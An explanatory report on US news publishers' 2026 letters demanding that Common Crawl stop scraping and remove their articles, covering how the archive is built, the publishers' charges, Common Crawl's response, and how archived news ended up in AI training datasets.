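# US news publishers' 2026 demand that Common Crawl stop scraping and remove their articles

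## What is Common Crawl and how does it copy the web?

In early June 2026, Digital Content Next (DCN), a trade body of US digital publishers, sent a cease and desist letter to the Common Crawl Foundation, a US nonprofit that copies billions of web pages a month into a free public archive. DCN told Common Crawl to stop scraping, keeping and sharing its members' protected content and to remove what it already held, as Tobitt reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Despite the headline, the demand covered only the members' content, not the whole archive.

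DCN represents publishers such as the Associated Press, The New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The News/Media Alliance (NMA), a trade body of newspapers and magazines, had sent Common Crawl its own letter on 29 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Both bodies object that Common Crawl copies news articles and AI companies train models on the copies. Whether their charges hold depends a good deal on how articles get into the archive and in what form they are kept.

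### Who runs Common Crawl, and for whom

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 and still chairs its board. He had co-founded Applied Semantics, an advertising technology company that Google bought in 2003, and then worked at Google until 2007. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, gives the fullest independent account of his motives. It quotes Elbaz as worrying that Google's store of data could make it "a monopoly of innovation". Elbaz was talking about Factual, a for-profit data company he started soon after leaving Google, but Baack thinks the same motive lies behind Common Crawl. The nonprofit's stated mission supports that reading, since it is to offer small startups and individuals the kind of crawl data that only large search companies used to have.

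Common Crawl began collecting web pages in 2008. According to its *About* page, Amazon began hosting the data for free in 2012, and the current crawler, CCBot, dates from 2013. Rich Skrenta, who created the search engine blekko, became executive director in 2023. Common Crawl had three employees when Baack gathered material that year and has about 18 now. The Elbaz Family Foundation provides most of its funding, and Tobitt reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also donated.

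Common Crawl says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its purpose is to provide a free copy of the internet to "researchers, companies and individuals" for research and analysis. Its staff try to filter as little as possible. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a page they removed might be useful to someone using the data. For example, a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in a country needs the hate speech left in.

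Baack found that for most of Common Crawl's existence, most of its users were researchers in various fields. They have used the data to improve translation software, predict trends and track the spread of disease. Economists have used its copies of European firms' websites to see which firms were adopting AI. Linguists can pull out pages in a language such as Swahili. Common Crawl is also a partner in the End of Term Web Archive, which preserves US federal websites when the presidency changes hands. Common Crawl counts more than 12,000 research papers that cite its data, but this total includes papers about language models, so it doesn't show how much the data is used for purposes other than AI.

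### From a newspaper's website to Amazon's cloud

When a newspaper publishes a new article on its website, CCBot can find the article's address (its URL) by following a link from another page, on the newspaper's own site or elsewhere. It can also read the newspaper's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers. The address may then enter CrawlDB, Common Crawl's database of candidate pages, which held about 25 billion URLs in August 2023, according to Baack.

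Each release of Common Crawl's archive, usually monthly, is called a crawl. Common Crawl caps the size of each crawl, so most candidates are left out. It chooses among them by rank, using a measure called harmonic centrality. To score a website, it counts the links on the shortest path to that site from every other site, then adds up the reciprocals of those counts. A site with direct links from 1,000 others, and with 10,000 more sites two links away, scores 1,000 + 10,000/2 = 6,000 from those alone. A high score gets a site into the crawl and increases the number of its pages included. Candidates that CCBot has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time, gain extra points. Large newspapers attract links from all over the web, so the ranking should favour them.

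Common Crawl never copies a whole site. Its FAQ describes the part it takes as "a randomly selected subset", but its crawl engineer told Baack that it includes the highest-ranking URLs of each domain. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), by Common Crawl staff members Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, also describes a list ordered by harmonic centrality. Common Crawl probably does select URLs by rank.

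Paris and colleagues also studied how consistently the same sites reappear from crawl to crawl. They modelled the reachable web as an urn from which each crawl draws a share *c* of the contents, while a share *α* of the contents survives until the next crawl. If all sites behaved alike, the fraction of one crawl's domains that reappear *n* crawls later would be *c* × *αⁿ*, which shrinks towards zero. For the crawls of 2020 to 2025, fitting this model to the overlap between crawls gave different values of *c* and *α* than fitting it to the running total of domains seen. Adding a permanent core of domains that every crawl includes largely reconciled the two. Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees*, a November 2026 blog post about the paper, puts the core at roughly 40% of all domains. The core consists of well-linked sites, presumably including most big news sites that let CCBot through.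 CCBot keeps returning to sites in the core but does not necessarily copy any particular article.

Once the article is on the list, CCBot checks the newspaper's robots.txt, a text file where a site's owner states which pages crawlers may request. If the file doesn't bar CCBot from the article, it sends an ordinary web request under its own name. Common Crawl publishes the IP addresses CCBot uses, so the newspaper can tell it from an impostor. CCBot waits a few seconds between requests to the same site and slows down if the server returns errors. The server sends back the page's HTML, the code and text that a browser turns into the page a reader sees. CCBot saves the HTML but usually not images or styling. It cuts off anything beyond 5 MiB; the limit was 1 MiB until March 2025.

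The saved copy, or capture, goes into a WARC file. WARC is the standard format for web archives, and one file holds a great many captures, one after another. Common Crawl's *Introducing warc2zip* explains that each capture consists of three records:

- the request that CCBot sent;
- the response from the newspaper's server, including the article's HTML;
- metadata, such as the time of the fetch and the language of the page.

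The November 2026 crawl has 2.20 billion pages in 100,000 WARC files, so the article shares its file with about 22,000 other captures on average. Common Crawl describes WARC files as "immutable once written", which is important when a publisher wants a single capture removed.

Common Crawl then makes two kinds of extract. WAT files hold metadata, including the links on each page, and WET files hold the plain text without the HTML. Common Crawl's *Get Started* page uses Wikipedia's entry on Saturn as an example. One capture of the full response is about 636,000 bytes, and the plain text from an earlier capture is about 80,000. The text of the newspaper's article is therefore stored in both the WARC file and the WET file.

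Finally, Common Crawl builds an index, a lookup table for the whole crawl. The article's entry lists the WARC file that contains the capture, the position where the capture starts, and its length. With those three values, anyone can fetch the article in one web request without downloading the rest of the file.

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists the parts of that month's release:

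| Files | Contents | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | Requests, full responses, crawl metadata | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT | Metadata and links | 14.26 TiB |
| WET | Plain text | 6.03 TiB |
| Non-200 responses | Error pages and redirects | 2.75 TiB |
| Two URL indexes | Location of each capture | 0.44 TiB |
| Robots.txt | The robots.txt files that CCBot fetched | 0.14 TiB |

The robots.txt files are the smallest item, but in a dispute like this one, outsiders can use them to look up which rules a newspaper had in place when CCBot visited.

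Common Crawl stores all of this in Amazon's cloud storage in Northern Virginia, and Amazon sponsors the hosting. Anyone can download the files for free without an account. Since April 2026, Common Crawl has also put copies of selected crawls on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. CCBot gathered the November pages between the 6th and the 19th, and Common Crawl announced the release on the 23rd, so an article fetched on the last day was available to download four days later.

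### A second crawl, only for news

Because a monthly schedule suits news poorly, Common Crawl also runs a separate, smaller news crawl. This crawl uses different software, and Common Crawl has released its WARC files daily since 2016. The news crawler finds articles through news sitemaps and the RSS and Atom feeds in which news sites announce new articles, so it doesn't have to wait for links to accumulate. An article can therefore be captured once in the news crawl and again in the monthly crawls.

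*INFINI-NEWS Corpus* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) gives an idea of how much news the crawl has collected. It describes a collection of article text extracted from the news crawl's files for August 2016 to April 2026, which is available only to academic researchers. The collection has about 1.36 billion articles, 38% of them in English, from some 133,600 hosts (a host is a web address such as a newspaper's main site or one of its subdomains). The yearly count peaked at 201.9 million in 2022 and fell 40% to 120.3 million in 2025. Publishers blocking the crawler may explain part of that drop, but feeds that stopped working would also lower the count.

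### How big the archive is

The November 2026 crawl holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts and totals 382.14 TiB uncompressed. About 768 million of the URLs, equal to 35% of the page count, were new to the archive. The rest of the crawl is repeat visits and duplicates, so a single article can appear in several crawls.

Recent crawls are smaller than earlier ones. Baack put each monthly crawl since 2017 at three to five billion URLs, and Common Crawl still advertises "3–5 billion new pages" a month on its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. The November release falls below that range in total URLs and even further below it in new ones.

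Common Crawl says its full archive, which includes every crawl since 2008, holds more than 10 PiB of data (a pebibyte is 1,024 TiB) and over 300 billion pages. The page count presumably includes repeat captures of the same page, so the number of distinct pages would be much lower. The archive covers a small part of the web. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that claims that it contains the entire web are "absolutely not true".

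### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A publisher can tell CCBot not to crawl its site by adding two lines to its robots.txt file: `User-agent: CCBot`, which names the crawler, and `Disallow: /`, which covers every page. The `Crawl-delay` rule only slows the crawler down. CCBot still fetches a blocked site's robots.txt file from time to time to check whether the rule has changed.

The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Common Crawl says that CCBot follows it, and Baack reports the same, though his evidence comes largely from Common Crawl's staff and documents. When Baack wrote, The New York Times was already among the sites that blocked CCBot from most or all of their pages.

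A newspaper that objects only to AI training also cannot use this rule to block that use and keep its pages available for others. Xue (2024) pointed out in *Balancing Discovery and Privacy*, a Common Crawl blog post that the organisation has since marked obsolete, that blocking CCBot withholds a site from people who build search indexes with the data as well as from those who train models. It also withholds the site from linguists and historians. The rule applies only to the newspaper's own site, so if a partner site republishes an article and allows CCBot, CCBot can copy the text from that site.

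The most important limit of robots.txt is that a new rule affects only future requests, because CCBot checks the file before it makes a request. Captures already in published WARC files are unaffected. For example, if a newspaper first blocked CCBot in 2023 and CCBot obeyed, later crawls contain no new captures from its site, but any captures made from 2008 until the block stayed in the archive and its index, and could still be downloaded. The newspaper has to ask Common Crawl to delete those older captures if it wants them removed.

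## What did the publishers demand in 2026, and how did Common Crawl respond?

In its letter of 29 April, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), the News/Media Alliance (NMA) mentions members who had asked Common Crawl to remove their old captures more than two and a half years earlier, "to no avail". About five weeks after the letter, DCN raised a similar complaint. Both trade bodies want Common Crawl to remove publishers' articles, but neither asks it to destroy the whole archive. NMA wants removal for publishers who ask, along with a ban on AI use. DCN wants Common Crawl to stop holding its members' protected content altogether.

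### NMA's letter of 29 April

NMA's chief executive, Danielle Coffey, addressed the letter to Rich Skrenta and asked Common Crawl to do four things:

- remove a publisher's content from the archive swiftly when the publisher asks;
- post a clear statement on its website about removal and publishers' rights;
- change its terms of use to prohibit AI use of the archive, and say that it may cut off users who break the rule;
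- put a warning on its opt-out registry, the public list of websites whose owners have sent it legal requests to be left out.

The request for swift removal has no deadline. NMA argues that Common Crawl is free to act, citing a clause in the terms of use that lets Common Crawl remove any crawled content "at any time and for any reason". But the clause doesn't resolve the technical difficulty that Common Crawl describes.

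In the public statement, Common Crawl would promise to remove content on request. It would also tell users that it doesn't own the pages and can't authorise anyone to use them, that it prohibits unauthorised use, including for AI, and that it respects publishers' right to forbid such use. It would offer to list publishers' contact details in the registry, so that a developer who looked up a newspaper there would know whom to ask for a licence. NMA's main complaint is that free copies make it harder for its members to sell licences to AI companies, and that AI products built with those copies then compete with the members' own work.

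The broadest demand is NMA's request that Common Crawl change its terms of use to ban using its "repository" for AI purposes. The repository includes pages from tens of millions of sites unconnected to NMA. Read literally, the ban would stop a university from training translation software on pages whose owners have no objection. NMA may not have meant that, because elsewhere in the letter it objects only to "unauthorized" uses, which would leave room for owners who agree. The ban would not delete anything, but it would restrict far more material than DCN's demand does. It would also be hard to enforce because anyone can download the archive without an account. Common Crawl would probably have to start identifying its users before it could cut any of them off.

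Common Crawl (2025) introduced the registry that September because many users of the data were "not aware of the legal notices" it had received. NMA considers the registry too weak to make them aware. The link to it was one of 27 at the bottom of the home page. In the announcement, Common Crawl said only that the listed owners had asked to be excluded from its crawls, and did not tell users to avoid those owners' pages. NMA wants Common Crawl to give users that instruction explicitly and treat any violation as a breach of its terms of use.

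The News/Media Alliance (NMA) described its letter more strongly in public than the text warrants. In a press release the next day, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, NMA said it was demanding that Common Crawl "stop its unauthorized scraping and storage of content", but the letter contains no general demand to stop crawling. In the letter, NMA thanks Common Crawl for its commitment to follow robots.txt, asks what interval "periodically" means for CCBot's rechecks of those files, and submits a list of sites for the registry. Coffey's own statement in the press release, which encouraged Common Crawl to "act like the good actor they claim to be", is closer to the letter's tone.

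### NMA's case about money and terms

Common Crawl presents itself as a resource for researchers. NMA disputes this, partly by citing Common Crawl's tax filings. By NMA's count, at least 8 of the 13 donors in 2024 had direct or close ties to leading generative AI companies or data brokers, and they gave more than 60% of the money donated that year. Over half of those donations came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, gave $100,000.

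These figures seem inconsistent with the usual description of the Elbaz Family Foundation as Common Crawl's main funder. The most likely explanation is that the mix of funders has changed. Common Crawl said in November 2025 that the foundation had supported it almost entirely for over fifteen years, and that several organisations, including some AI companies, had begun to contribute more recently. NMA's category is also loose, because "closely affiliated" is open to interpretation and NMA doesn't name all eight donors. The donations give AI companies a visible stake in the archive, but NMA offers no evidence that any donor has influenced what Common Crawl crawls or removes.

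NMA also cites the indemnity in the terms of use, in which users of the archive promise to cover Common Crawl's losses from claims over what they did with it. The indemnity expressly covers developing, training and deploying AI systems, infringing copyright, and anything the end users of an AI system do. NMA says that Common Crawl "invites such use" by obtaining the indemnity. That seems fair, since the terms treat AI training as an expected use. NMA also says that the terms tacitly acknowledge that unauthorised use is unlawful, a remark that PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, connects to the indemnity. This argument is weaker, because an organisation can want protection from lawsuits even if it expects to win them.

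### The sites in Exhibit A

NMA attached a list, Exhibit A, of publishers that wanted to join the registry or add more domains to it. Bloomberg Law put the number at 20. They include CNN, NBCUniversal, USA Today, McClatchy, Vox Media, Ziff Davis, Newsday, the Seattle Times and the owner of the Boston Globe. Advance and the BBC had already opted out and were adding domains. The New York Times, The Washington Post, News Corp and The Guardian are not among the 20 because they had sent Common Crawl their own requests.

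The list has many hundreds of web addresses. USA Today's entry alone has more than 200, most of them for local newspapers such as the Des Moines Register and the Detroit Free Press. CherryRoad Media and Emmerich Newspapers listed dozens of small-town papers, which are unlikely to have lawyers to pursue a web archive for them.

Much of the list isn't news in the ordinary sense. People Inc. listed Allrecipes and Brides, Outdoor Sportsman Group listed Guns & Ammo, and Vox Media listed well over a hundred blogs about individual sports teams. Fandom listed its whole domain, where fans write most of the pages. Although both sides talk mainly about journalism, NMA's requests also cover recipes, health advice and video game guides.

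The list also includes some domains three times and a few addresses that look like test servers. The Boston Globe's owner asked for its mobile apps to be covered, although CCBot copies web pages rather than apps. Common Crawl would have to clean up the list before matching it against its index.

### DCN's cease and desist letter

DCN wrote through its lawyers and took a harder line. Tobitt, who saw the letter for the trade publication Press Gazette, gives the fullest account. The letter's exact date is less certain. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, gives 3 June and says DCN's chief executive, Jason Kint, announced the letter the next day. Neither Tobitt's report of 9 June nor Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* of 10 June dates the letter.

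DCN demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" protected content from DCN's members and remove the members' content already in its datasets. The protected content includes paywalled and subscriber-only articles, but also anything "copyrighted". Copyright covers nearly every news article from the moment someone writes it, so the demand includes free articles too. Because the demand also covers "retaining" content, Common Crawl could not comply just by keeping its crawler off the members' sites. It could still crawl and publish the rest of the web.

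DCN backs these demands with four charges. One is that Common Crawl "flagrantly infringed" copyright by making and distributing datasets that contain DCN members' work. In DCN's view, this would be a legal problem no matter what anyone later did with the copies.

It also accuses Common Crawl of supplying AI companies, knowing that they reproduce the protected content. According to DCN, Common Crawl markets its datasets "for free" to businesses, which use them to develop products that compete with or replace the publishers' own. This charge depends much more on what the AI companies do. If their training counts as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, it is harder to blame Common Crawl for helping them.

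DCN also argues that Common Crawl has reversed the burden of permission. "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime," its lawyers wrote, meaning that Common Crawl should have asked before it copied anything. NMA agrees in principle, and wrote that no copyright holder is required to opt out. It was still willing to use Common Crawl's opt-out system, and in the same sentence it submitted the sites of 20 publishers that wanted to opt out. DCN wants its members' content removed without their having to use that system.

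The last charge concerns what Common Crawl told publishers about removal. DCN understands that in some cases Common Crawl confirmed that it was following a publisher's instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. DCN's lawyers wrote that such statements "may have been inaccurate or misleading" and might amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, which is roughly a false statement, made knowingly or carelessly, that harms someone who relies on it. This is the most tentative charge and the only one that doesn't depend on copyright, so Common Crawl could win on fair use and still have to answer it. The outcome would depend on what Common Crawl told each publisher and when.

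### How the two letters compare

| | NMA | DCN |
|---|---|---|
| Existing captures | Remove a publisher's content when it asks | Remove members' content |
| Future crawls | Add 20 publishers' sites to the opt-out registry | Stop scraping members' protected content |
| Use by others | Prohibit AI use of the archive and warn users | Stop sharing members' protected content |
| Legal pressure | Letter from the chief executive that reserves all rights | Cease and desist letter from lawyers that alleges infringement and possible misrepresentation |
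| Speaks for | News, magazine and digital publishers, 20 of them listed | Large US digital publishers |

The memberships overlap. NBCUniversal appears in NMA's Exhibit A, and Search Engine Land lists it, along with Fox, as a DCN member. A company that belongs to both has asked to join the opt-out registry through one trade body and rejected the idea of opting out through the other.

NMA's approach would leave articles in the archive if their publishers never ask for removal, including small papers that may not know Common Crawl exists. DCN's approach spares its members the paperwork, but Common Crawl would still need to know which sites they own. Tobitt's account doesn't mention a DCN list of domains like NMA's.

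Neither letter obliges Common Crawl to do anything, but DCN's puts on record that Common Crawl knew of the objection, which could matter if a publisher sued over later copying. The trade bodies probably would not sue, because a US copyright claim normally has to come from someone who owns rights in the work, which here means the publishers. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on whether member publishers are willing to go to court.

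### What Common Crawl said

By early December 2026, Common Crawl had given no known public answer to either letter. Skrenta declined to comment when Tobitt asked him about DCN's, so Tobitt quoted a message Skrenta had posted to a Common Crawl forum. In *Common Crawl Foundation*, a quarterly update dated 7 June, Skrenta (2026) wrote that the organisation was contributing to open standards through AIPREF. This Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group is developing a standard way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. He added that Common Crawl was still refining the opt-out registry with "helpful feedback from the community".

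The update is a weak substitute for a reply. It discusses language coverage, research tools and standards, but doesn't mention NMA or DCN. It had 11 views almost a day after he posted it. The standards work also does little to meet DCN's demands. A machine-readable preference, like a robots.txt rule, affects only future visits. Search Engine Journal points out that publishers would still have to opt out, whereas DCN wants crawlers to ask for permission first.

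Much of what the June news reports presented as Common Crawl's position dated from November 2025. That month, The Atlantic reported that articles Common Crawl had agreed to remove were still in the archive. Skrenta replied that the organisation had not lied to publishers and that CCBot did not go behind paywalls. Common Crawl also said at the time that it had made the changes publishers requested "to the extent technically possible", and that its small team could not delete material from such a large archive in real time. Search Engine Land put some of these denials under the words "Common Crawl pushes back", so readers could easily mistake them for a reply to DCN.

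They may still be a fair guide to what Common Crawl would say. Skrenta had also told The Atlantic that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Common Crawl has not publicly withdrawn that statement, which is nearly the opposite of DCN's view that copying needs permission first.

### What Common Crawl did

Common Crawl does seem to have acted on the simplest of NMA's requests. By 9 June, its registry had an entry from NMA listing more than 900 news websites, according to Tobitt. These are presumably the sites in Exhibit A, which would mean Common Crawl added them within six weeks.

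There is less evidence that Common Crawl issued the warning NMA also wanted. By September 2026, Common Crawl had renamed the registry the "Opt-Out Ledger" in its website menu, but the menu item still linked to the September 2025 announcement. In that announcement, Common Crawl informs users of the legal requests but does not forbid them to use the pages. No post title on Common Crawl's blog between the April letter and late November refers to either letter or announces new terms of use.

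Common Crawl's blog shows its continued interest in AI, and it apparently had no intention of closing the archive to AI developers. Between its May and June releases, after NMA had asked it to prohibit AI use, it published a free guide for marketers called the AI Visibility Audit, which explains how a website can "stay visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. That summer it also joined Project Tapestry, an AI Alliance initiative to advance open AI, and offered its expertise in web data.

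Common Crawl also continued its standards work. Its *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) describes a staff member's July trip to attend working groups that will help determine how websites treat crawlers like CCBot. One topic was what "machine readable" should mean. The answer could affect what a publisher has to do for its refusal to count, but only with crawlers that respect the standard.

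The monthly crawls continued throughout. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) says that CCBot gathered that month's pages between 2 and 18 June. If DCN did write on 3 June, the crawl had already started and ran for another two weeks. It collected 2.10 billion pages, including 479 million URLs new to the archive. The releases from July to October each held between 2.14 and 2.17 billion pages, and another followed in November.

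These totals show that Common Crawl didn't stop crawling altogether, which neither trade body had asked it to do, but they can't show whether it stopped crawling the publishers' sites. Common Crawl limits the size of each crawl, so if CCBot skipped all 900 sites in NMA's entry, pages from other sites would take their place. The June crawl drew on 40.8 million hosts, so losing 900 would not be noticeable. A better test would be to search the public indexes of the crawls since June for the publishers' domains.

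### No lawsuit so far

Search Engine Journal wrote in June 2026 that DCN's next step would depend on how Common Crawl responded. By early December, neither side had taken further public action, and no settlement or lawsuit against Common Crawl over the letters had come to light.

At least one DCN member has sued a different intermediary between publishers and AI developers. In the autumn of 2026 The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, they accuse it of scraping news articles and selling them to leading AI companies as training data. Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, reports that the Times tested the service that lets other companies' software query Brave's search engine, and that it returned 1,291 of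 the 1,295 words in one Times article.

The newspapers' accusation against Brave resembles DCN's charge that Common Crawl knowingly supplies AI companies, but two differences could make Common Crawl a less attractive target. The newspapers say that Brave sells the content, while Common Crawl is a nonprofit that gives its data away. They also separately claim revenue that Brave earned by replacing the advertisements on their pages, and neither NMA nor DCN accuses Common Crawl of anything similar.

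## How did news articles in the archive become training data for AI models?

DCN accuses Common Crawl of knowingly supplying AI companies with its members' articles. But the archived pages need a lot of work before developers train a model on them. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens. Raw web pages are poor material for this because so much of each page is menus, cookie notices and adverts. Baack found that AI developers never train on the archive as it stands. They filter it first or, more often, download a derived dataset, which is text someone else has already filtered from the archive.

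### From captures to training text

The AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb, one of the best-documented datasets derived from Common Crawl, in 2024. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they turned 96 crawls into 15 trillion tokens of English text. To choose between methods, they trained small models that differed only in their training data and compared their scores on standard tests.

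To use any newspaper article in those crawls, Penedo and colleagues first had to extract its text from the HTML. Common Crawl already offers plain text in its WET files, but they found too much menu text in it. They instead ran an open-source extraction tool on the WARC files, which took more computing time but led to clearly better models.

They then removed adult sites with a blocklist and kept only pages that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. This step would remove a Spanish article from Telemundo, whose sites NMA listed in its Exhibit A. They also removed pages that were very repetitive or showed other signs of low quality, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

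Many of these were duplicates. To find them, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which detects near-copies without comparing every pair of pages word for word. It splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and reduces those runs to 112 numbers. The chance that any given number matches between two pages equals *s*, the fraction of their combined five-word runs that appears in both. Penedo and colleagues divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when *s* is 0.75 and over 99.9% when *s* is 0.9. They kept one page at random from each cluster of duplicates.

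This particularly affects news agency stories. If forty newspapers run the same Associated Press story, FineWeb will probably keep one copy per crawl, under the web address of a randomly chosen newspaper. Even if the other 39 newspapers left the archive, the story would still be in the dataset.

Penedo and colleagues expected the best results from removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once. That left only 4 trillion tokens, and the models barely improved. It removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. In the one old crawl they examined, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens. As a result, an article that CCBot captured in ten monthly crawls can appear in FineWeb ten times.

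A final set of rules cut the total to 15 trillion. Some of these rules remove pages where few lines end in punctuation or most lines are very short. Edited news prose should pass them more easily than a shop's product list.

The same team also made FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection from FineWeb. They had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, used the ratings to train a classifier that needed less computing power, and kept the pages it scored at 3 or more out of 5. Models trained on the selection got 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 33% with FineWeb itself. The classifier favours history, culture and politics over business, entertainment and travel, so a newspaper's foreign reporting probably has a better chance of being kept than its film reviews.

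Older derived datasets used cruder methods. Google researchers built C4 from a single crawl in spring 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". That list could easily exclude a court report about a sexual offence. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, made Pile-CC with a classifier that selected pages similar to ones Reddit users had shared and upvoted. According to Baack, EleutherAI set the similarity threshold to get the amount of text it needed.

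All of these are separate files from the archive, so a capture that Common Crawl deleted would not disappear from them.

### What GPT-3 took from the archive

GPT-3 is long out of date, but it is the clearest example because OpenAI published the proportions of its training data in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI started with 41 of Common Crawl's monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed plain text. Filtering reduced this to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Their classifier favoured pages that resembled text they already considered good, such as Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit.

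They then added four other sources and trained the model on 300 billion tokens in total. They drew more heavily, relative to size, on the sources they thought were better.

| Source | Tokens available | Weight in the mix | Weight × 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 180 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 22% | 66 billion |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 24 billion |
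| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 24 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 9 billion |

The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. Dividing 180 billion by 410 billion gives 0.44, the number of passes that OpenAI made over the filtered Common Crawl text, so more than half of that text was not used in training. If OpenAI drew passages at random, any one news article in the filtered set had roughly a 44% chance of being used. Finding a particular article in the dataset therefore doesn't prove that GPT-3 was trained on it, but a publisher with thousands of articles there can be almost certain that some were used.

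Common Crawl supplied 60% of the tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Baack writes that it made up more than 80% of the model's tokens, and Common Crawl's home page briefly advertised 82% in 2023. Both figures match Common Crawl's share of the tokens OpenAI had available (410 billion of 499 billion).

### How much of it was news

The 60% covers everything that passed the filter, including blogs, company websites, forums and recipes as well as news. The GPT-3 paper doesn't break the text down by website. C4 is a reasonable substitute, since it comes from the same period and researchers have counted its sites.

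Jesse Dodge and colleagues ranked those sites in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and were surprised to find Google's patent search first. News was also well represented, and they named The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera as examples. In 2023 The Washington Post sorted C4's websites by subject. News and media ranked third, behind business and technology, with about 13% of the text the Post could categorise. If news made up the same share of GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl text, news from that source would be about 8% of what the model trained on. The true figure could be higher, since OpenAI's filter favoured pages like those that Reddit users link to, and Reddit users link to a lot of news.

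A single publisher's share is far smaller. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint lists at least 16 million unique records of its content in Common Crawl's archive. The Times is a party to the lawsuit, but anyone can check a count like this against the public indexes. The archive has 300 billion or more pages, including repeat captures, so the Times's share is very roughly one in 19,000. The Times also said in the complaint that a filtered 2019 crawl, apparently C4, contained about 100 million tokens of its content. Penedo and colleagues give C4's size as 172 billion tokens, which makes the Times's share about 0.06%.

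*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) studied what happens when developers train models without websites that refuse crawlers, and it gives a more recent count. Ten of the 50 largest sites it filtered out were news or magazine sites, including the BBC, The Guardian, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Those ten held about 1 billion tokens in total, compared with about 10 billion for nine medical sites on the same list.

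In its letter, the News/Media Alliance says that developers typically train on datasets that "disproportionately include" its members' work. Developers' filtering methods give this some support, because a filter that looks for full sentences, or for pages that people share on Reddit, will tend to produce a dataset with a higher share of professional journalism than the raw crawl. Some developers have also added news deliberately. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) lists the training data for a model that Microsoft and Nvidia built. The data included two Common Crawl snapshots and, as its own item, RealNews, a collection of news articles that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's separate news crawl has more than a billion articles but seems to have mattered much less, since Baack found only one model that used it.

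OpenAI also collected news articles directly. It built WebText2 by following links from Reddit, and many of those links led to news sites, so GPT-3 would have learned from some Times articles even if Common Crawl had never copied any.

### Which models have used the archive

Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them, or 64%, were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. The real number may be higher, because some developers disclosed too little for him to tell. C4 and Pile-CC were among the most popular versions. Meta used two versions for its first Llama model because it found that variety helped.

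By then the archive had become hard to leave out of training data. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl text partly because omitting it would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Baack thinks that generative AI in its current form would probably not have been possible without Common Crawl. That seems plausible for GPT-3 and for the many research groups that couldn't afford a crawler, but less so for Google, which had its own copy of the web.

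Developers of open models still relied on the archive in 2025. Besides FineWeb, they could use DCLM, which a group of universities and companies made by extracting 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and filtering them down to about 4 trillion. Nvidia made Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, nearly a third of them generated by a model that rewrote web pages. The rewriting makes a publisher's work harder to find, because it can keep an article's facts while changing its wording. Hugging Face trained its SmolLM3 model on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, among other sources. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used Common Crawl for most of the text in the first stage of training its OLMo 3 models.

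Much less is known about the models most people use. OpenAI named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3 but, as Baack notes, disclosed nothing about the training data for GPT-4. Meta described its sources for the first Llama but gave no details for Llama 2. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their methods of choosing data as "closely guarded trade secrets", and that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. A leading company's newest model may therefore have been trained on a news article obtained through Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, a licence from the publisher or all three, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

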